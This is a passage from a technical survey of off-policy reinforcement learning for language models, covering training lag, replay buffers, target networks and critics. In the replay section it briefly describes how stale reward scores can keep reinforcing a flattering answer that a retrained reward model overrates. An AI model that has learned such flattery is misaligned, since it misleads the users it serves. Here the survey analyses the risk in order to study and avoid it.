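| Song and colleagues | $S=32$ | Updates between copies of the weights | 0 to 31 |
| Xu and colleagues | $s=16$ | Steps by which the generator trails the learner | 16 |
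| Zheng, Zhao and Chen | $s=256$ | Updates that each response spends in a buffer | 256 to 259 |
| Hu and colleagues | $K=3$ | Versions of the weights, 16 updates apart | 0 to 47 |

Even so, different definitions of lag can't explain the conflicting results for M2PO. Zheng, Zhao and Chen make four updates per training step. If Xu and colleagues also made four updates per step, their lag of 16 steps would still be only 64 updates.

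The learning rate doesn't explain the difference either, since all three groups used $10^{-6}$. The model and training data also don't explain it, because two groups trained the same Llama model on the same problems. On the seven benchmarks both groups used, lag lowered the baseline's score by 3.0 points in one test and 3.5 in the other. M2PO recovered about 95 per cent of that loss in its inventors' test but under 40 per cent in the test by Xu and colleagues.

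Sampling is a more plausible explanation. Xu and colleagues generated responses at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which makes the data less varied, whereas Zheng, Zhao and Chen sampled from the full distribution. But Li and colleagues also sampled from the full distribution, and M2PO still fell short. Li and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, as M2PO's inventors did, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain their result.

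Three differences remain between Li and colleagues' test and the original. Li and colleagues compared methods within 300 steps, while the original runs lasted 4,000 updates, and on the 32-billion-parameter model M2PO at first trailed on-policy training and then caught up. They also used 144 responses per update rather than the original's 512, so their gradients were noisier. Finally, the original test artificially delayed every response by the same number of updates, whereas in a working asynchronous system long answers to hard problems tend to be the oldest.

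Some of M2PO's success may also have little to do with lag. In the M2PO paper, M2PO trained on old data beat GRPO trained on fresh data by 3.6 points on the smallest Qwen3 model. Old data are unlikely to be better than fresh data, so part of that gain probably comes from M2PO's gentler clipping, which might help on-policy training as well.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a lag of 256, the product of average lag and learning rate is about 170 times the level at which Song and colleagues' Llama runs collapsed. Yet Zheng, Zhao and Chen's clipped GRPO run on the 32-billion-parameter model lasted 4,000 updates without collapsing, though its reward was lower. Song and colleagues say that the constants in their collapse rules depend on the model and the set-up, and this gap is too large to justify applying one system's constants to another.

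Training can therefore work at a lag of 256 updates in at least one set-up, but that lag isn't a safe default. Most of the other methods tested in the M2PO paper broke down early at that lag, including TOPR, which had been stable on old data in its own tests. VCPO's good result at a lag of 128 also comes only from the group that developed it. At lags of 8 to 16, where several groups have results, uncorrected training loses between three and seven points on single-turn mathematics.

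### Lag limits in large runs

Developers of large models have allowed much shorter lags. Noukhovitch and colleagues say that their asynchronous method was used to train Tülu 3 with a lag of one step.

DORA sets an explicit limit of $K$ versions. The generators can't move on to a newer version until every response from the oldest one has reached the trainer. Hu and colleagues set $K=3$ in a test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Over 100 steps, the reward stayed close to that of the synchronous run, and on 128 GPUs the system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second. Two other asynchronous designs ended with lower rewards. One of them lagged by only one version, so the length of the lag can't fully explain the lower rewards.

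Hu and colleagues also argue that a lag of this size does not harm data quality. Responses from the current version were correct 58.9 per cent of the time, and those one version older 55.6 per cent. When the researchers compared only prompts of similar difficulty, the gap nearly disappeared. They conclude that older responses look worse because hard problems take longer to answer. This is plausible, since the older responses had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for current ones. But the comparison is close to circular, because the researchers sorted prompts into difficulty bands by the share of correct responses, so the shares within a band were bound to be similar. Their other argument is better. The model improved by only 0.11 percentage points per step, so a version three steps old should be about 0.3 points less accurate. Neither argument addresses the bias that old responses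 introduce into the gradient.

Meituan used DORA on 4,096 processors to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. DORA generated responses 3.6 times as fast as the company's synchronous system on mathematics and tool use, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agentic tasks.

Such short limits may be impractical for training agents. Zheng, Zhao and Chen give the example of a model that repairs software by editing files and running programs. A single attempt can take more than 100 minutes, and running the tests that determine the reward takes another 5 to 20. If an update takes one minute, the trainer can make 120 updates before the reward is available, even if the response never waits in a pool. To stay within a limit of a few updates, the trainer would have to pause or collect far more responses for each update.

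## Replay buffers

A replay buffer deliberately stores old responses and their rewards for reuse in training. Asynchronous systems also train on old responses, but only because some delay is unavoidable. Nearly all the evidence on replay for language models comes from tasks with automatically checked answers. Replay is harder with rewards learned from human preferences, because a stored reward can go out of date.

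### Replay before language models

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in 1992 for simulated agents that learned by trial and error. An agent stored each transition (a situation, the action it took, the reward and the next situation) and learned from it several times. In 2015 DQN, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, made replay a standard part of deep reinforcement learning. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls replay indispensable in that field.

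Replay let an agent reuse experience, which was slow to collect because a robot or a game had to run to produce it. Consecutive transitions were also nearly identical, so replay drew training examples at random from a large store, which mixed situations from many different games.

DQN stored the latest million transitions and made one update, using 32 of them, for every four new transitions. It therefore used each transition about eight times and kept it for 250,000 updates. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) defines the *replay ratio* as the number of updates per new transition, which was one quarter for DQN. Enlarging the buffer leaves this ratio unchanged but raises the age of the oldest data.

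DQN could learn from such old data because it predicted the value of actions. A transition recorded from a game remains accurate however the policy changes, and DQN recalculated the training target each time it drew one. Prioritised experience replay, a later refinement, draws transitions more often if the network's prediction for them was badly wrong.

### What carries over

The argument for reusing data to save resources also applies here, because generation takes up most of a training step. Agents that use tools need even more resources. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions with a search engine. A batch of 128 prompts, with eight attempts at each and up to five searches per attempt, can take over 5,000 searches, and ordinary training uses the results for only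 one update. Yang and colleagues argue instead that generating text takes relatively few resources because it needs only the model itself. It does take few compared with running a robot, but a developer has to compare it with the compute needed for an update.

The mixing argument is weaker because a batch for a language model already contains responses to many unrelated prompts. Replay can even add correlation, because it uses the same response in several updates. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a convergence proof for policy optimisation in general, and finds that correlation among replayed samples increases the variance and that a larger buffer adds a penalty for staleness.

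Replay also has a new use in language model training, which is to keep rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, only 12 per cent of groups of eight responses contain a correct one. Without replay, the trainer uses that correct response once and discards it.

The main obstacle to reusing stored responses is that they soon become stale, because a language model's policy changes quickly. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, add that GRPO can't refresh an old advantage the way DQN refreshed its targets, because an up-to-date advantage would require a new group of responses to the same prompt.

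### A buffer for responses, step by step

A typical training step with replay runs as follows:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a checker or reward model scores them.
2. The system draws some older responses from the buffer.
3. The trainer calculates advantages and importance weights and updates the model on both sets.
4. The system stores the new responses and deletes some old ones.

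In *DyJR* (2026), a method for keeping a model's responses varied, each buffer entry holds the prompt, the response, the step at which the model wrote it and the probability the model then gave each token. Ma and colleagues' FreshPER also stores the reward and a priority. Importance weights need the token probabilities, and once the model has changed, recovering them requires reloading its old parameters.

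#### Drawing and deleting

The system can draw entries uniformly or by priority. With priorities $p_i$, the usual rule is

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

If one response has priority 4 and another has priority 1, the first is four times as likely to be sampled at $\alpha=1$, twice as likely at $\alpha=0.5$ and equally likely at $\alpha=0$.

The simplest deletion rule removes the oldest entry when the buffer is full. The maximum age of a response then depends on how many enter per step. A buffer with room for 10,000 responses goes back 10 steps if 1,000 enter at each step, but 20 if only 500 do. Yoo and colleagues drop groups in which every response got the same reward, and the share of such groups varies between models and during a run, so the number of responses entering the buffer also varies. They therefore delete responses by age, after 10 steps.

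*DyJR* stores only correct responses and keeps them for at most eight steps. It adds up to 20 per cent of the new responses to the buffer during the first 20 steps, when the model's responses are losing variety fastest, and 5 per cent afterwards. FreshPER deletes the entry with the lowest priority. *Le Critique* (2026) uses a buffer to train a value model, not the policy, and uses each response at most twice.

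#### Mixing old and fresh responses

Yoo and colleagues compared two ways of filling a batch of the same size. One kept all the fresh responses and added half as many old ones. The other drew the whole batch from a single pool of old and fresh responses, as DQN did. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the choice made little difference to average accuracy. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 8 or 16 attempts averaged 51.0 per cent when all fresh responses were kept, 39.1 per cent with the pool and 40.9 per cent without replay.

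#### Advantages in a mixed group

The trainer also has to decide what to compare an old response with. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds two stored correct answers to 16 fresh responses and calculates the advantages over all 18. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and all 16 fresh responses fail. On their own, their advantages would all be zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. With the stored answers, the mean reward is 0.11. Before the usual division by the standard deviation, each stored answer gets an advantage of $+0.89$ and each fresh failure $-0.11$. The group now contributes to the update, but its baseline, the mean reward, no longer measures the current model's performance, because it depends partly on how many successes the developer adds.

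Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid this in their method, RePO, by calculating advantages separately for fresh and replayed responses. Yoo and colleagues keep each response's advantage from its original group, which can become badly wrong. For example, the only success among eight attempts has a normalised advantage of $+2.65$. If the model later solves the same problem seven times in eight, a fresh success would get $+0.38$, so the stored success has seven times the weight it should. The age limit is there partly to prevent this.

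### How often to reuse a response

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal et al., ICML 2026) treats buffer design as a trade-off between the compute needed for generation, the noise from stale responses and the diversity of the data. In its basic buffer, generators keep adding responses, the oldest ones drop out, and the trainer samples uniformly without removing what it draws. Because responses can be reused, the trainer can process more of them than the generators produce, so developers can move some processors from generation to training.

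Let $c$ be the cost of generating a response divided by the cost of training on it once, $u$ the average number of uses per response, and $h$ the number of updates for which a response stays in the buffer. The analysis gives an upper bound on the compute that training needs to reach a given precision. Apart from constant factors, the bound is

$$v(h)\Big(1+\frac{u}{c}\Big)\Big(\frac1u+\frac1h+\kappa\Big)$$

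The first bracket is the compute per new response, measured in units of the cost of generating it. The second bracket describes the noise in an update. It shrinks if the trainer uses each response more often or if a larger buffer offers more variety, but it can't fall below $\kappa$, which represents the correlation between stored responses. The factor $v(h)$ rises with $h$ because older responses give noisier updates. For a given buffer, the best number of uses is

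$$u^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\kappa+1/h}}$$

Suppose generation takes 80 per cent of the compute when each response is used once, so $c=4$, and let $h=8$ and $\kappa=1/8$. The best number of uses is then four, and using each response once with the same buffer would require 56 per cent more compute. If generation took four times as much compute, the best number of uses would double to eight.

Strict on-policy training uses each response once. Under the formula, each response should be used more than once whenever $c$ exceeds $\kappa+1/h$, so Arnal and colleagues conclude that strict on-policy sampling is suboptimal when generation takes a lot of compute. A developer can't evaluate the formula before training, though, because $v$ and $\kappa$ depend on the model and aren't yet known.

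The main experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems with checked answers. The baseline assigned six processors to generation and two to training. With a buffer, assigning five to generation and three to training worked well. If the baseline uses every response once, this split uses each response 1.8 times on average and needs a third less compute per update. The best buffers reached the baseline's accuracy with up to about 40 per cent less compute.

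Replay slightly reduced what the model learned per update, so it saved compute only because each update required less of it. Larger buffers slowed learning further but made training more stable and sometimes raised peak accuracy. The model's responses also stayed more varied, and its chance of solving a problem within several attempts improved more than its chance of solving it in one. A plausible reason is that older responses come from versions of the model that had not yet settled on a few ways of answering. Arnal and colleagues also tried drawing correct responses from the buffer more often and replacing GRPO with asymmetric REINFORCE, and both gave promising early results.

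*ReFlow* (2026) objects that this evaluation was limited in scale and scope. It also points out that replay changes the balance of work between generators and trainers, so a buffer doesn't guarantee faster training unless the system adjusts.

### Choosing what to replay

Arnal and colleagues' savings needed no selection beyond keeping recent responses. Other methods try to find the most useful ones. The main results, in per cent, all come from checked answers:

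| Method | What it replays | Model and test | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEP | Correct answers from an earlier run | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| ExGRPO | Confident correct answers to partly solved problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Advantage priority | Responses with large advantages, up to 10 steps old | Qwen3-4B, five mathematics benchmarks | 27.8 | 29.4 |
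| FreshPER | Responses with large rewards, discounted by age | Qwen2.5-7B, questions answered with a search engine | 50.8 | 74.2 |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because each method had its own baseline and tests.

#### Successes from an earlier run

RLEP needs a complete training run before replay begins. Zhang and colleagues trained a model for 400 steps, had it answer every problem 64 times and stored the correct answers. They then restarted from the original model and mixed those answers into its training. The first run took 380 steps to reach its best accuracy on AIME 2024. The second run matched that accuracy after 135 steps and ended higher. On AMC 2023, another competition, accuracy rose from 77.0 to 82.2 per cent.

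The 135 steps don't include the first run, so RLEP doesn't reduce the total training for a developer who starts from scratch. It is useful to someone who already has a finished run and wants a better one. Adding stored failures didn't help, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training. A restarted model may rarely make the mistakes of a fully trained one, so discouraging them would help little. That would reconcile the finding with the experiments on TOPR, where failures were useful.

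#### Partly solved problems

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores the model's correct responses and sorts the problems by the model's latest success rate. It samples most often the problems that the model solves about half the time. For each sampled problem, it replays the correct response with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose tokens the current model is least uncertain about. A problem leaves the buffer once the model solves it in every attempt.

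ExGRPO performed best when half of the problems in each batch were replayed. At 75 per cent, it performed worse than on-policy training. Each replayed problem comes with one stored response and seven fresh ones, so when half of the problems are replayed, only one response in 16 is old. Replay therefore saves only about 6 per cent of generation.

The stored responses also have little direct influence on the update. ExGRPO replaces a token's importance weight $w$ with $w/(w+0.1)$, and differentiating this gives the strength with which the token pulls on the model:

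| Change in the token's probability since it was stored | Ordinary weight | ExGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fell to a tenth | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| No change | 1 | 0.08 |
| Rose tenfold | 10 | 0.01 |

This reverses the usual correction, because tokens that have become rare count the most. Zhan and colleagues intend it to preserve exploration, and it may help the model keep unusual reasoning steps. But because of the reversal, their description of the weighted estimate as unbiased doesn't apply to the method they used in training.

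ExGRPO gained an average of 3.5 points on mathematics across five models. One of them, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, collapsed in on-policy training because it solved too few problems. The buffer kept the model's early lucky successes, which fresh sampling would have lost, and replaying them gave it enough reward to keep learning.

The evidence for the selection rule is weaker. ExGRPO weights problems by success rate, using a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Success rates only run from 0 to 1, so the curve is almost flat over that range, and a problem the model solves in one attempt out of eight gets 93 per cent of the weight of one it solves half the time. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 increases this to 97 per cent, yet average accuracy fell from 48.4 to 46.2 per cent. Such a small change in sampling is unlikely to lower accuracy by two points,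 so differences of that size may be noise. The gain over on-policy training with this model was only three points.

#### Large advantages

Yoo and colleagues set each response's priority to the size of its advantage, which favours rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. At their setting of $\alpha=0.5$, a single success in a group of eight responses gets about 27 per cent of the group's draws, compared with 12.5 per cent under uniform sampling.

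The four-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs with replay. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.6 points, but its results varied much less. A single run with eight billion parameters showed no gain.

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 15.8 per cent without replay, 16.2 per cent when drawing uniformly from the buffer and 16.6 per cent when drawing by priority, so about half of the gain came from replay alone. The priority mattered more for the chance of solving a problem in several attempts, which was 27.6, 29.0 and 32.4 per cent respectively. Each figure comes from one run.

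This method uses extra compute because it generates as many fresh responses as the baseline and also trains on old ones. With equal training compute, the four-billion-parameter model was 0.75 points ahead of GRPO on four competition benchmarks, after seeing 14 per cent fewer prompts.

#### Priorities that fade

FreshPER multiplies the priority of a response by a factor that shrinks with its age $\Delta$ in training steps:

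$$p=(|R|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/500}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The priority halves about every 350 steps. Ma and colleagues derive this form from the effective sample size, which can't exceed $n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for $n$ old responses. They assume that the KL divergence between the current and the old policy grows in proportion to the number of steps.

For each batch of fresh data, the trainer made extra updates from the buffer. FreshPER had the highest peak score on all seven main tasks, while replay with the same priority but no age factor did worse than on-policy training on every one. On the search task, replay without the age factor reached 33.6 per cent. On a simple version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with scores from $-1$ to $3$, FreshPER reached 2.30, on-policy training 0.49 and replay without the age factor $-0.91$.

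The absolute value of the reward is an odd measure of usefulness in Sokoban. An attempt that scores $-0.9$ gets almost the same priority as one that scores 1, so the model's early failures may have crowded out better attempts. If so, the age factor corrects for a poor choice of priority as well as for staleness. The factor is also surprisingly weak, since even the oldest response would keep 46 per cent of its priority in a run of 390 steps, the length of one of the tests.

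Other details weaken the comparison with on-policy training. On some tasks, the off-policy runs also clipped advantages more tightly and used no KL penalty. On FrozenLake, a navigation game, on-policy training reached 29.7 per cent. FreshPER reached 30.5 per cent in the main comparison but 26.6 per cent in a later test, apparently with the same settings. So the small gains are unreliable, though the 23-point gain on the search task is too large to dismiss for this reason. Ma and colleagues found no benefit on an easy navigation game or on grade-school mathematics that the model could already do.

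### Good prompts or old responses

A buffer that returns to promising problems changes both the prompts and the responses used in training, and either change could help. *Prompt Replay* (2026) separates the two changes by storing only the prompts. It keeps problems of medium difficulty, prefers those the model solves about half the time, and mixes them with new problems after a waiting period. The current model writes new responses to every problem, so the data remain on-policy.

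Prompt selection matters a great deal in GRPO because the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward. With eight responses per group, this happens 85 per cent of the time for a problem that the model solves in 2 per cent of attempts, but less than 1 per cent of the time for one that it solves in half. Prompt selection therefore increases how much the model learns from each generated response without any off-policy data, but it doesn't reduce the number of responses the model has to generate per update.

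Much of ExGRPO's gain could come from its prompts, since 15 of every 16 responses in its batches are fresh. Its stored responses seem to contribute something, because choosing them at random worked less well than choosing those with low entropy. A cleaner test would train on the same prompts with and without the stored responses. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their evidence, since they didn't compare replay with methods that generate extra responses until enough groups contain both successes and failures.

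Arnal and colleagues' uniform buffer is better evidence for reusing responses. It doesn't favour any kind of prompt, so its saving must come mainly from using each response more than once.

Prompts also stop being useful once the model learns to solve them easily. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found in *Plug-and-Play Data Module for Code RL* that programming problems of uncertain difficulty, which were important for generalisation, soon became easy for the model. A buffer that never updates its difficulty estimates will keep returning to problems the model has already mastered.

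### Narrowing, noise and outdated rewards

A checker evaluates only the final answer, so a buffer of successful responses can include flawed reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer. Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect", in which the model repeatedly trains on such responses and learns their mistakes. In one case, they found that a model had begun to write invalid code blocks in its answers to mathematics problems, and they traced this to high-entropy responses in the buffer. Preferring low-entropy responses reduces this risk but increases the risk of too little exploration, because the model repeatedly trains on responses it was already likely to produce.

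Replay preserved the variety of the model's outputs in Arnal and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't necessarily narrow them. Their basic buffer kept both failures and successes and replaced old samples with new ones. A buffer that keeps only the most confident successes gives the model far fewer alternatives to learn from.

Mixing many versions of the policy also adds noise. When Yoo and colleagues raised the age limit from 10 to 60 steps, average accuracy on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.6 to 15.3 per cent, slightly below the accuracy without replay. Even with the 60-step limit, clipping affected less than 1 per cent of the replayed tokens, so a low clipping rate doesn't show that a buffer is fresh enough. Parthasarathy's *How Much Stale Rollout Reuse Can Verifier-Based RLOO Tolerate?*, a Stanford student project on an arithmetic puzzle, found that heavier replay needs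 a lower cap on the importance weights.

Rewards did not become outdated in these experiments, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct. In RLHF, however, developers may retrain the reward model during training, and the new version can score an old response differently. Suppose a flattering answer scored 2 when its group averaged 1, and the retrained reward model gives it 0.5 and leaves the average unchanged. Its advantage should fall from $+1$ to $-0.5$. If the buffer kept the old score, training would keep reinforcing an answer that the new reward model scores below average. Prioritizing responses by reward or advantage would make this worse, because the responses that a reward model overrates most are among those with the highest scores.

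Rescoring stored responses takes much less compute than generating new ones, since the reward model only has to process existing text. But the buffer must then keep whole groups of responses, because a rescored response stored alone can't be compared with others. If the score includes the KL penalty, the trainer also has to recalculate the penalty as the policy changes.

There is little direct evidence on replay with learned rewards. In summarisation runs by Bartoldson and colleagues, which drew on a shared store of responses, the win rate depended on how often the trainer used recent ones. Zhan and colleagues also tried ExGRPO on about 7,000 chat prompts with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an existing reward model, replacing the success rate with the spread of rewards within a group. The average over three chat and instruction-following benchmarks rose from 20.0 to 21.7 per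 cent, a result they call preliminary. The spread is harder to interpret with a learned reward, since it can reflect differences in quality between responses or inconsistency in the reward model.

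## Target networks and other slowly changing copies

DQN recalculated the training targets of stored transitions using a *target network*, a copy of its value model that changes more slowly than the model itself. Standard RLHF keeps several extra models but no target network. In language model training, target networks appear mainly where a value model learns from stored conversations. A similar technique in preference training is to update the reference model during training.

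### A target that moves with the model

DQN's value model $Q_\theta(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$. The true total is known only when the game ends, but *bootstrapping* lets the model learn from a single transition by using the observed reward plus the model's own prediction for the next situation $s'$ as the target. The same parameters then produce both the prediction and its target. An update that raises the prediction for $s$ usually raises it for $s'$ too, because consecutive situations look alike. This raises the target, and the next update moves the prediction toward the new, higher value.

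DQN therefore computes the target with older parameters $\theta^-$:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Training moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards $y$, and at fixed intervals the system copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$. Between copies, the model is fitting fixed numbers. Many later methods replace the periodic copy with a running average, known as Polyak averaging, after every update:

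$$\theta^-\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta^-+\tau\,\theta$$

At $\tau=0.005$ the copy keeps 99.5 per cent of its old value at each step, so the share of any earlier version halves in about 138 steps. At $\tau=1$ the copy equals the current model, and at $\tau=0$ it never changes.

### Why old data make bootstrapping dangerous

Value estimates can grow without limit when training combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which means using a model whose parameters are shared across many situations. Researchers, including Yang and colleagues, call this combination the "deadly triad".

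A game with two situations shows how value predictions can diverge. Play passes from $A$ to $B$ and then ends, with no reward, so both true values are zero. A model with a single parameter $w$ predicts $w$ for $A$ and $2w$ for $B$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the learning rate is 0.1, and $w$ starts at 1. If the buffer holds only the transition from $A$ to $B$, the target for $A$ is $1.98w$, and every update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. After 100 updates, the predicted value of $A$ is about 11,500.

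Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this. With a separate table entry for each situation, the prediction for $A$ would stop at 1.98. With the actual total reward as the target, $w$ would shrink to zero. On-policy data would contain the step out of $B$ as often as the step into it, and the step out lowers $w$ more than the step in raises it.

A target network only slows the growth in this example. If it copies $w$ every 100 updates, $w$ settles at 1.98 before the first copy and near 3.9 before the second, so it roughly doubles each time.

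The delay may bring no benefit when a method uses no old data. In *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) trained simulated and physical robots with a method that bootstraps but learns from each sample once, as it arrives. On simulated tasks they added a target network and tried values of $\tau$ across the whole range. No value improved on having no target network, and only large values, which keep the copy almost equal to the model, did about as well. The method did need other stabilisers, such as rescaled errors. On one humanoid task the bootstrapped targets ranged from −20 to 8,000.

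### Why standard RLHF has no target network

A reward model scores a response once, when it is complete. REINFORCE and GRPO apply that score to every token, so no prediction enters the target. PPO does have a value model, called the *critic*, which predicts the final score from the text so far. Write $V_t$ for its prediction before token $t$. PPO's usual advantage estimate is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots,\qquad \delta_j=(r_j+\gamma V_{j+1})-V_j$$

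where $r_j$ is the reward at token $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the total reward minus $V_t$. The critic is then only a baseline, and it learns from actual rewards, which don't move.

With a smaller $\lambda$, the targets also depend on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda=0.95$, an error term 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6 per cent, so the advantage of an early token depends almost entirely on the critic. But PPO calculates its targets before updating and holds them fixed for the batch, which comes from a nearly current policy. This keeps training steady for a few updates, as a target network would.

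The protection is weaker in long, multi-turn tasks. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) describes how errors in the values of intermediate turns spread backwards and compound, and reports a failed PPO run with a 7B Qwen2.5 model on multi-turn search.

Many developers drop the critic. Yang and colleagues explain that the critic is typically a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed, and that developers can instead get a baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt.

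The models that are easy to confuse with a target network differ in purpose and timing:

| Model | Purpose | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Fixes the point from which the KL penalty measures distance | Never, in the standard recipe |
| Snapshot that generated the data | Supplies the denominator of the importance weights | At each new round of generation |
| Critic | Predicts the final score, for use as a baseline | At every critic update |
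| Target network | Supplies the next-step predictions in a critic's targets | By periodic copy or running average |

The critic isn't a copy of the policy, since it outputs a value rather than text. Developers commonly initialise it from the reward model.

### Critics trained on stored conversations

Bootstrapping is more attractive when each turn requires a slow exchange with a person or a website. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, built a language model agent around a critic with true target networks. The critic treats a whole utterance as one action, so a dialogue of twenty turns has twenty steps instead of hundreds of tokens. Training works as follows:

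1. The agent talks to its environment. A buffer stores the conversation so far ($s$), the agent's utterance ($a$), the reward ($r$) and the conversation after the reply ($s'$).
2. One value model, $Q$, learns to predict $r+\gamma V^-(s')$ from stored turns, where $V^-$ is the delayed copy of a second value model, $V$.
3. $V$ learns to predict $Q^-(s,a)$, the delayed copy's value for a new utterance that the current policy writes in a stored conversation.
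4. Both copies move towards their current versions by Polyak averaging.
5. The policy writes new utterances in stored conversations and learns from them by REINFORCE, with the critic's advantage in place of a reward model's score.

The policy update uses newly generated utterances in old situations, so the method needs no importance weights. But it relies on $Q$ being accurate for utterances that nobody has tried in the environment. To limit overestimates, Zhou and colleagues train two versions of each value model and use the lower prediction.

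ArCHer was tested on a text-based detective game, online shopping and guessing games, with a small GPT-2 model as the policy. The environment supplied the reward in every task. ArCHer matched the best earlier method on the detective game and outperformed all earlier methods on the harder tasks. On Twenty Questions, where every turn without a correct guess costs a point, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

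That is the basis for the claim of a hundredfold saving, but a score of −17 is easy to reach. In a separate test without new conversations, a model that only imitated the dataset scored −16.8. The saving may be different at scores high enough to be useful.

Old data clearly helped. Learning on a city-guessing game was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 conversations. Larger buffers made it stable, and beyond a certain size, further increases made no difference. The contribution of the target networks is less clear, because the main ablations varied the buffer, the baseline and the underlying models but kept the target networks.

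It also matters whether each step is a token or an utterance. Zhou and colleagues tried DQN with single tokens as steps, and it never succeeded at a task. Their theory bounds the worst-case error of a token-level critic at $\gamma\sqrt L$ times that of an utterance-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. For $L=64$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this factor is 7.6.

Using a critic is riskier when nobody collects new data. On a fixed Twenty Questions dataset, a critic-based method that kept the policy close to the data scored −14.1, while imitating only the best conversations scored −15.4. Replacing the method's cautious policy update with plain REINFORCE lowered the score to −20, the worst possible. This probably happened because the policy moved to utterances that were absent from the data and whose values the critic overestimated, with no new conversations to expose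 the error.

Yang and colleagues' June 2026 survey calls off-policy critics "unexplored" for language models, but ArCHer, which the survey describes in a later chapter on hierarchical methods, uses one. The survey also makes a narrower claim, that nobody has trained a language model by differentiating through the critic, as some robotics methods do. ArCHer is consistent with that claim because its policy uses only the critic's scores.

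*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is another exception. It trains a critic that writes a short forecast of how a task will go. The target for each forecast combines the next observed step with the critic's own forecast from there, so the critic can learn from single stored steps. *FOCUS* (2026) is also an exception. It trains a critic for long agent tasks on recursive targets and holds those targets fixed during training. Off-policy critics are rare and have so far been used mostly for agents.

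### The policy as its own value model

Yang and colleagues divide value-based methods for language models into two groups. In the first, the language model stays frozen, and a separate value network adjusts its token probabilities during generation. The second group has no separate critic to update from a buffer. The language model itself encodes the values, through the same link between log-ratios and rewards that underlies DPO and the regression losses.

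He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the second approach. They define the value of a token as $\rho\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the snapshot that generated the data and $\rho$ is a temperature. The target is the response's reward, minus the group mean, plus the average value of all possible next tokens. They explain that without the snapshot, the target drifts as the policy changes and the values tend to diverge.

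The snapshot thus partly serves as a target network by fixing the zero point, but the current model still calculates the next-token term, which the update treats as a constant. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 48.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, all with checked answers, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best rival method.

The theorem behind the method explains less of the trained model's success than the paper's title suggests. He et al. prove that, for problems with a right or wrong final answer, the best next token is the one with the highest value under a policy that picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, such a policy would almost never finish a correct solution, so nearly all the exact values would be close to zero. Sampling according to them at the recommended temperature would produce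 almost random text. The model's success must therefore come largely from the practical approximations.

### Stale advantages

Importance weights on single tokens don't correct the tokens' advantages, which are also out of date in old data. A token's advantage depends on what follows it, and an older policy generated that continuation. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this *advantage staleness* in *COPC*.

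Suppose that a solution is one token from its end. The old policy chose the right token 20 per cent of the time and the current one does so 80 per cent of the time. A critic fitted to the old data gives this point a value of 0.2, although it is now worth 0.8. COPC corrects the value by weighting each of the critic's errors with that token's clipped ratio $\bar\rho_j$. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, as in the experiments, the corrected value is

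$$\hat v_t=V_t+\sum_{j\ge t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

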